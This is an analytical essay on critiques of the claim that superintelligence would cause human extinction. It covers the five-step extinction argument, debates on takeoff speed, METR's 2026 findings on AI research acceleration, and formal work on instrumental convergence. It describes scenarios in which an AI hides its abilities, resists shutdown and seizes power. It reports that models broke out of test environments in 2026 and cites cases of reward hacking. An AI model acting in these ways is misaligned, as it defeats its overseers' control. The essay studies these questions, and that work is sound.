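# Critiques of the extinction framing of superintelligence risk and what they imply for governance

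## The extinction claim and the three kinds of objection to it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. Worry about it dates back at least to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a book, *Superintelligence*, to the subject. The version of the worry that now dominates public debate is that a superintelligent system would kill every human being. The extinction framing is the practice of presenting the danger of advanced AI chiefly in this way. People object to it for largely unrelated reasons, and the debate is hard to follow mostly because both sides conflate them.

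The best-known expression of the framing is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on May 30, 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The hundreds of people who signed it included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, a US congressman and a former UN disarmament chief also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

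The signatories committed themselves to less than readers often assume. Their sentence gives no mechanism for extinction and doesn't mention superintelligence or machines with goals of their own. Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a plague could have signed it sincerely. The organizers also didn't ask anyone to drop other concerns. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, urged governments to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment."

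### Extinction, existential risk and catastrophic risk

Extinction means that every human dies. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*), and humanity could lose its potential with billions of people still alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. In another of her cases, survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity could recover.

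Some sources use "existential risk" more narrowly, to mean only the risk of extinction. In 2022 legislation, the US Congress defined it as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction," as quoted in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also recommend the narrow meaning, because the AI debate is mostly about extinction. They found that both defenders and critics used "catastrophic," "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Ord's broader sense is better, because "extinction" already names the narrower one, and without a separate term it is hard to state the view that AI might ruin the future while leaving people alive.

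Two remarks by Hinton show how easily a speaker can move from extinction to existential risk. He once said that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI systems wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the risk at "more than 50%, of the existential threat." *The Problem* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes the remarks side by side. They need not conflict, because Hinton set no 20-year limit in the later remark, and "the existential threat" may cover futures in which people survive but lose control for good. But a listener who takes both figures as the chance that everyone dies would raise their estimate of that chance fivefold without any new evidence.

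### The argument in five steps

There is more than one way for AI to figure in the end of humanity. Swoboda and colleagues separate accidents and misuse, such as a small group making a bioweapon with AI's help, from cases in which an AI pursues goals that clash with human interests. The extinction argument is about AI with goals of its own. Its strongest current statement comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and Nate Soares is its president. Their thesis covers a superintelligence that any company or group, anywhere, builds with "anything remotely like current techniques," in the words that Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes from the book, and the title gives the result. Laid out as a chain, the reasoning is:

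1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals are misaligned: it pursues ends that its makers or users did not intend.
3. It seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. It has the means to kill everyone.
5. Nobody stops it.

On the first step, MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is far easier than evolving a larger brain. Their favorite precedent is the board game Go, which AlphaGo Zero went from not knowing at all to playing better than any human in three days. They also expect AI systems to get better at improving AI systems, and so to improve faster still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

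The second step draws on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as two axes of a graph on which every point is a logically possible agent. A system could be brilliant and care only about the number of paperclips in the world. This is a claim about what is possible, and it does not make misalignment likely. To argue that misalignment is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a claim about how companies make AI. Engineers start with billions of random numbers and let an automated process adjust them until the outputs are good, rather than writing goals into the model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) relates their main analogy, which is to evolution. Evolution favored ancestors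 who liked sweet food, because sweetness meant energy. Once their descendants had the chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect training to instill drives that match human wishes only inside the training environment.

The third step is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent similar subgoals: to keep existing, to gain resources, to improve its own abilities and to prevent anyone from changing its goals. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips both have a reason to avoid shutdown, because neither can do its task once it stops running. The argument doesn't assume that the AI hates people. MIRI compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because captures help it win. People would be in the way because they depend on land, air and energy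 that the system could use for something else, and because they might build a rival superintelligence. They might also die as a side effect if rapidly multiplying machinery gave off enough heat and waste. Yudkowsky and Soares point to orangutans, whose forests people cut down without wishing them any harm.

To explain how a superintelligence could cause extinction, MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, which amounts to about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would still take time, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. It answers that a fast mind would use much simulation and few tests, as engineers do when planning a space probe, and would favor tiny machines or engineered microbes that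 work quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict the actual method of killing. They say the method is hard to predict but the outcome is easy, as a spectator can be sure that Stockfish will beat a human without knowing its moves. The argument relies heavily on that analogy, but chess has fixed rules and a board that both players can see.

The last step is about whether people could stop a superintelligence. On MIRI's account, it would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, and it could prepare several attempts at once, only one of which would have to succeed. Spotting the danger would not be enough, because a careful laboratory that halts its own project does not halt a careless one. MIRI also sees hope here, because people can still choose not to build a superintelligence, which is why the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with "If." It wants governments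 to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide.

Every step has to hold for the conclusion to follow. If a reader gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 59 percent chance. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive response soon. Reaching that figure this way requires an average of about 98 percent per step. They can be that confident because they do not treat the later steps as separate uncertainties. In their view, once a far more intelligent system has the wrong goals, its motive, means and ability to evade control all follow from its nature. Critics who treat the steps as independent already disagree with them on this point.

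Carlsmith (2021) made an earlier six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, with similar reasoning about power, but its conclusion is existential catastrophe. In Ord's sense, that would include a world where humans live on but are permanently powerless. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show the stronger claim that everyone dies.

### The claim returns to the news

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the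 internet* that the message was familiar. But it followed an unusual summer in which both companies announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, replying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger personally estimated the chance of this at more than 10 percent within the next decade and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation.

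Coxon gave up shares to speak. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before they vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. That reduces the suspicion of hype in his case, but not for colleagues who stayed. Hubinger's number is one informed person's judgment, without a published calculation behind it, and Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low. The number does at least refer to a definite outcome, the death of all humans within ten years. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, was less precise. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Marks on "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)," which again combines extinction with other outcomes.

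A 10 percent estimate also requires much less confidence in the argument than MIRI's does. If the whole 10 percent came from the five-step argument, each step would need a probability of only about 63 percent on average. Hubinger and Yudkowsky can therefore both be alarmed and still disagree considerably about the reasoning.

### Three objections that come apart

Some critics dispute how likely a step in the extinction argument is. They hold that superintelligence is not coming, that it would not seek power, or that people would have many chances to intervene, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Showing that one step is impossible would defeat the extinction argument. More often, critics argue that a step is less likely, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

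Other critics think the chain describes the wrong failure modes. AI might go terribly wrong without a rogue superintelligence. A dictator might use it to rule forever, or many smaller disruptions might weaken society until it collapses, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. These outcomes could happen even if all five steps are true, and Kasirzadeh signed the 2023 Statement. MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) grant part of the point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which lists misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in as major risks alongside loss of control.

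The third kind of objection is political and concerns the effects of influential people talking about extinction, whether or not AI ever causes it. Critics say this talk draws attention away from immediate harms, such as bias and surveillance, or that it serves the companies that engage in it. Testing these claims means examining laws, budgets and news coverage, since experiments on AI models will not settle them.

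In practice, critics raise these objections together. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative," and doubted that a superintelligence would fail to care about human values. In the same answer, she said that focusing on existential threats takes attention from what matters now. Her doubt about values is an objection to the second step of the chain. Her remark about attention is a political claim that could be true even if that doubt were mistaken, because people can discuss a real danger in harmful ways.

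A person can therefore accept any one of these objections and reject the other two. An engineer might find all five steps convincing and still believe that public warnings push governments to race each other. A skeptic might think the chain has no chance of happening and still see no harm in the warnings, if they led to better testing of AI. The historian who expects slow collapse need not take a view on either the chain or the warnings.

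The three kinds of objection have different implications for law. If no AI could get the means to kill everyone, the worldwide ban that MIRI wants would lose its main justification. If the argument for extinction is sound but leaves out other dangers, the ban could be right and still do nothing about a tyrant who uses existing AI. If the only problem is that talk of extinction gives the wrong people influence, the remedy is to listen to other people as well, which doesn't change the probability of extinction.

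## Whether superintelligence will arrive and how fast it would gain power

The extinction argument starts with the claim that someone will build a superintelligence. Proponents usually add that the system would go from useful to overwhelming before anyone could respond. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, if superintelligence arrived in 2070 after decades of visible progress, people would have had long practice at controlling weaker systems. Most skeptics about this step dispute the claim about speed, and few deny that AI will keep improving.

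### Methods, applications and adoption

The best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions adapt to it. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

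Their argument starts by dividing AI progress into three stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the language models behind chatbots. Companies turn those methods into applications. People and organizations then adopt the applications, which often means changing how they work. Methods can improve suddenly, but applications and adoption take longer, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely scale up each round of practice on real roads.

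In another example, the software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the infections it predicted were ones doctors had already spotted. Even a technology that works can take a long time to have much effect. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in the early use of generative AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used it, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours.

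The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argues that they study the most cautious adopters when the most aggressive ones set the pace. In one study, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval, even though hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool. The group also doubts that two decades of work on self-driving cars reveal any fixed limit on how fast AI can advance. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI may be slow only because current methods need so much data.

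The doctors' figure is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because it counts anyone who uses the tool at all, and their point was about how much people use it. The argument about teenagers is better, though more efficient learning would not remove the need for drug trials or other experiments on people. The group's best reply is that the adopters who matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its newest model for its own research, and its staff already know how to use it. If the danger starts there, the history of electric factories is a poor guide to the time available. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for slow adoption doesn't cover armed forces.

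### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that capability alone does not give an AI power, meaning the ability to change its environment. They focus on power because they consider intelligence too vague to measure on a single scale. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, an AI that could trade better than any banker has no effect on markets until someone gives it an account and money, or acts on its advice.

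Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two views of how AI could escape human control. On both, rising capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can break the link between capability and power, because they expect a clever enough system to find a way to get what it needs. They therefore try to break the link between power and loss of control by ensuring that a powerful AI would not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they put little trust in alignment and want to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Their methods include audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and the security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

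This distinction reveals a gap in the extinction argument, because an AI could be brilliant without controlling factories, armies or laboratories. But an AI could also gain access that nobody granted it. The models that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 reached real computer systems without permission. Breaking into a computer is still far from controlling a country, and Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security is what they recommend. The AI Futures Project replies that ordinary security works against ordinary attackers, but a superintelligence would be more like a hostile intelligence agency.

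Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI would outclass people who have AI tools of their own. They made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that people are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project accepts that limits exist but sees no reason for them to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and then learned to combine their judgments.

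The prediction already looks weak for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment. Persuading a technician to commit sabotage would be harder. Still, the findings make it hard to maintain that human persuaders were already close to the limit.

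### Whether self-improvement would run away

The idea that AI could advance faster than any institution can respond rests mostly on Good's intelligence explosion, the feedback loop of AI improving AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Rapid growth often stops. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to the population growth of the time predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. World population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

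Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, since the subject itself gets harder, whoever studies it. He also warns of bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only about ten times faster. Chips need factories, and factories need energy and materials. Finally, in chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance.

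These are good reasons for doubt, but diminishing returns alone do not prevent an explosion. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the supply of research grows. If each doubling of AI's ability takes 50 percent more work than the last, a fixed human staff will need 50 percent longer for each one. But if AI does the research, and each doubling of its ability also doubles its working speed, each doubling will take only three quarters as long as the last, because 1.5 times the work is done at twice the speed. If the first doubling took a year, an endless series of them would fit into four years. If each doubling instead took two and a half times as much work as the last, each would take 25 percent longer, and progress would slow even though AI did all the research.

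*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that when ability grows in separate rounds, it becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains in ability add up to infinity. Any minimum length for a round therefore rules out a literal singularity. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, for example, infinitely many rounds would take forever. Even with that limit, one doubling a month would multiply ability about 4,000 times in a year.

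Real growth would hit physical limits long before infinity, and it could stall much earlier. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a few successful generations do not guarantee sustained acceleration. Later generations may need more computing power, and checking that a new system is better may take more resources each time. But the extinction argument requires only an AI good enough to defeat human opposition, not infinite growth or even Thorstad's several orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how many doublings that would take. Thorstad's objections therefore make a sudden leap less likely, but they don't make superintelligence impossible.

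Other skeptics go further and doubt even artificial general intelligence, which usually means one system that can do all economically valuable work, a lower bar than superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, describes it in its title as an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance." If artificial general intelligence is an illusion, the first step of the extinction argument, that superintelligence will arrive, fails. The claim that the idea distracts governance is political and would need separate evidence.

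*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues instead from the historical record. As of November 2025, El Louadi found no AI that had improved itself in a sustained and autonomous way in the sixty years since Good's prediction. Experiments had produced modest gains and then levelled off, and people had devised every major new design. Annual spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This comparison proves little, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The lack of acceleration was a better argument, but it held for only about a year.

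### The pace of research in 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's rough guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

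The estimate is uncertain because different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Yet even the low estimates point to some acceleration, whereas El Louadi had found none.

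The result also bears on Thorstad's bottlenecks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in computing power would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experimental computing matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report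 a speedup of about twelve times.

If that is right, bottlenecks reduced a tenfold gain in researchers' speed to a twofold gain in progress, but they did not stop the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's conclusion that it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Thorstad could fairly reply that one good year is weak evidence about growth over many orders of magnitude. El Louadi's strict claim also still holds, because people direct the research at Anthropic and no AI has yet carried out a sustained program of self-improvement alone.

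The AI Futures Project reacted quickly. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, it judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. The project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast should not count as independent support for METR's finding.

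A better reason to take early dates seriously is the record of past forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions and found that most were too low. AI experts did better than the public or professional forecasters but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

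### The gap between ability and effect

Narayanan and Kapoor warned against trusting benchmark scores. An AI can pass the bar exam without being able to practice law, because the exam tests the part of the job that is easiest to measure. Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence of adoption. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth of leading AI companies' revenue at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in early 2026. Forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Businesses do not spend that much on something they barely use, so the strongest version of the claim about slow adoption now looks wrong.

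The benefit to customers from this spending is less clear. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what is worth building, check that it works and persuade others to use it. Cotra estimates the same kind of loss inside Anthropic, where faster researchers still wait for experiments. The findings are also close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, and they come from the industry that adopted AI most eagerly.

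Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although two matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Those are serious weaknesses in a system that is supposed to take over AI research, though one organization's tasks are a small sample.

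Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil still gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That chance, within a little over two years, is too high to justify ignoring the possibility that superintelligence will arrive.

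By late 2026, the claims that AI had hit a ceiling, or that it could not speed up its own development, looked much weaker. The claim that gains in AI's abilities produce real-world effects slowly, and smaller ones than the gains suggest, had held up much better. How much this slowness protects people depends on how an AI would gain power. If people must hand over power by connecting AI to banks, hospitals and power grids, slow adoption gives them time to notice problems and stop. But if a superintelligence could emerge inside a company and take what it needed, slow adoption elsewhere would mostly make the danger harder to see. The public would notice only a modest rise in new software, because the best evidence of acceleration would be in the company's redacted files. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic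 risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

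## Whether an advanced AI would turn against people

Slow adoption protects people only from an AI that waits for them to grant it access. According to the extinction argument, a superintelligence would not wait, because its goals would be misaligned and power would help it achieve them. Philosophers have attacked both claims, which are the second and third steps of the argument. For years they argued mainly about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been able to draw on the behavior of real AI agents.

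### Whether intelligence would correct bad goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis behind the second step in one sense of "intelligence" but think the argument for existential risk needs another. They reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and people could not control it.
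2. Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

In premise 1, intelligence means more of what people have, including the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide to lose because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. In premise 2, intelligence means only skill at finding the means to a given end. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning halfway, so a defender has to choose one meaning. Müller and Cannon think either choice ruins a premise. A machine with the wider kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, which casts doubt on premise 2. A machine with only the narrower kind doesn't look dangerous, because a chess program that cannot reason about anything beyond the board cannot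 plan to seize the electricity supply.

Müller and Cannon illustrate their objection with an imaginary descendant of the Go program AlphaGo. The extinction argument works only if this program realizes that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but never realizes that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that it could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

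The argument for AI risk does not need the arbitrary assumption that a machine could reason about means but not about its own goals. A machine could ask whether anything matters more than winning and answer no, because it would judge by the standards it already has. Or it could understand exactly what people consider wrong and not care, as a competent fraudster does. Müller and Cannon anticipate both replies. They treat the first as a form of relativism about goals, and say that the second requires moral insight without moral motivation, which defenders would have to show is possible. But the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that such a mind could exist. Refuting it requires showing that reflection always leads to decent goals, and Müller and Cannon show only that people sometimes revise their goals.

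The orthogonality thesis is modest, which also limits the conclusions its defenders can draw from it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses them of a "switcheroo" in which they argue that hostile AI is possible, then draw conclusions that require it to be likely. A person could devote their life to counting grains of sand, but that possibility is no reason to expect many people to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares escape this criticism, but only because the second step of their case rests almost entirely on their argument about training.

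AI training has already gone wrong in small ways. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these systems were primitive and that language models understand much more about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew the right answer, but weaker evidence about what a model would do while pursuing a goal of its own.

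### What an agent with random goals would choose

The third step is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to survive and gain resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this claim by imagining a superintelligence that always chooses the act with the highest expected value. Its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, to represent our ignorance of what an AI would want. If the claim is true, such an agent should choose survival and resources more often than chance would predict.

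Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, an AI might benefit from controlling the world's computers but still have better options than trying to take control of them.

Gallow finds that random desires favor neither act in a single choice between two, because every set of desires that makes seizing resources the better act has an opposite set that makes it the worse one. More complex decisions do bias the agent toward acts with more predictable results, toward keeping its present desires, and toward acts that leave it more choices later. Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that the agent picks an act more often than it would by choosing at random. None of these biases is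 toward survival or resources as such.

A small example shows when an AI does better by keeping its options open. Suppose it can take prize A now, or wait and choose between B and C. It knows how much it wants each prize, and those wants are random numbers between 0 and 1. It waits unless A is its favorite, so it waits two times in three. With ten prizes to choose from later, it would wait ten times in eleven. This is the simplest form of the intuition behind instrumental convergence, since the calculation uses no information about what the AI wants.

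Now suppose that waiting carries a risk, p, that people will switch the AI off before it chooses, an outcome worth 0 to it. The better of two random prizes is worth 2/3 on average, so the chance that the AI waits falls to (1 − p) × 2/3. Once the risk exceeds one in four, the AI takes A more often than not. With ten later prizes the break-even risk is 45 percent, and it stays below 50 percent however many prizes are added. An AI with random goals therefore tends to keep its options open when doing so is easy and safe. If people are alert and the AI is weak, it will more often take what it can get immediately.

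Favoring more choices can also lead an AI to risk its survival. In one of Gallow's cases, an AI can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and if it survives it faces the same decision again. Playing can lead to many later choices and stopping leads to none, so an AI with random desires is more likely to play. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges even the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational.

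Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. By this definition, an AI usually has more power if it stays running, because it can still do nothing, which Tarsney treats as equivalent to being switched off.

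Gallow can resist that last step, because an idle AI and a deleted AI leave behind slightly different worlds, and an agent might care about the difference. Tarsney answers such worries by arguing that someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to be averse to power than attracted to it. These possibilities cancel out, which leaves the usefulness of power as a reason to seek it. That seems right, but it matters only if real AI goals are anything like random, which Tarsney doesn't claim.

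Tarsney also proves that many positions cannot be ranked by power unless one knows what the agent wants. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of a sixth. An agent that only wants to avoid one of the outcomes should choose the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should choose the second, where the chance of that outcome is a half instead of a third.

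The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better, whatever the agent wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of total control, and of rather little use for one among many strong rivals. That gives MIRI some support for refusing to treat the steps of the extinction argument as separate uncertainties, because whether an AI would seek power depends partly on whether it has the means to win. But the same point helps critics who think no AI will get such means, since their objection to the fourth step also weakens the third.

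### How much power an AI would want

Even an AI that seeks power might stop well short of a takeover. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that most would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The extinction argument depends on the third claim, but most of the arguments given support only the first. Thorstad illustrates the gap with his own case: he has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can want power without wanting to obliterate every rival. An AI that still depended on human labor would also have a selfish reason for restraint.

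Some researchers have used mathematics to study whether an advanced AI would turn against people. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 studied agents that earn a score for each state they occupy. In a much simplified version, an agent can spend the rest of its time switched off, in one room or in another room. The scores 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six orders. "Switched off" gets the top score in only two of them, so the other four give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Adding rooms increases that share. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for positions that offer more options, and conjecture that agents that plan far ahead will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

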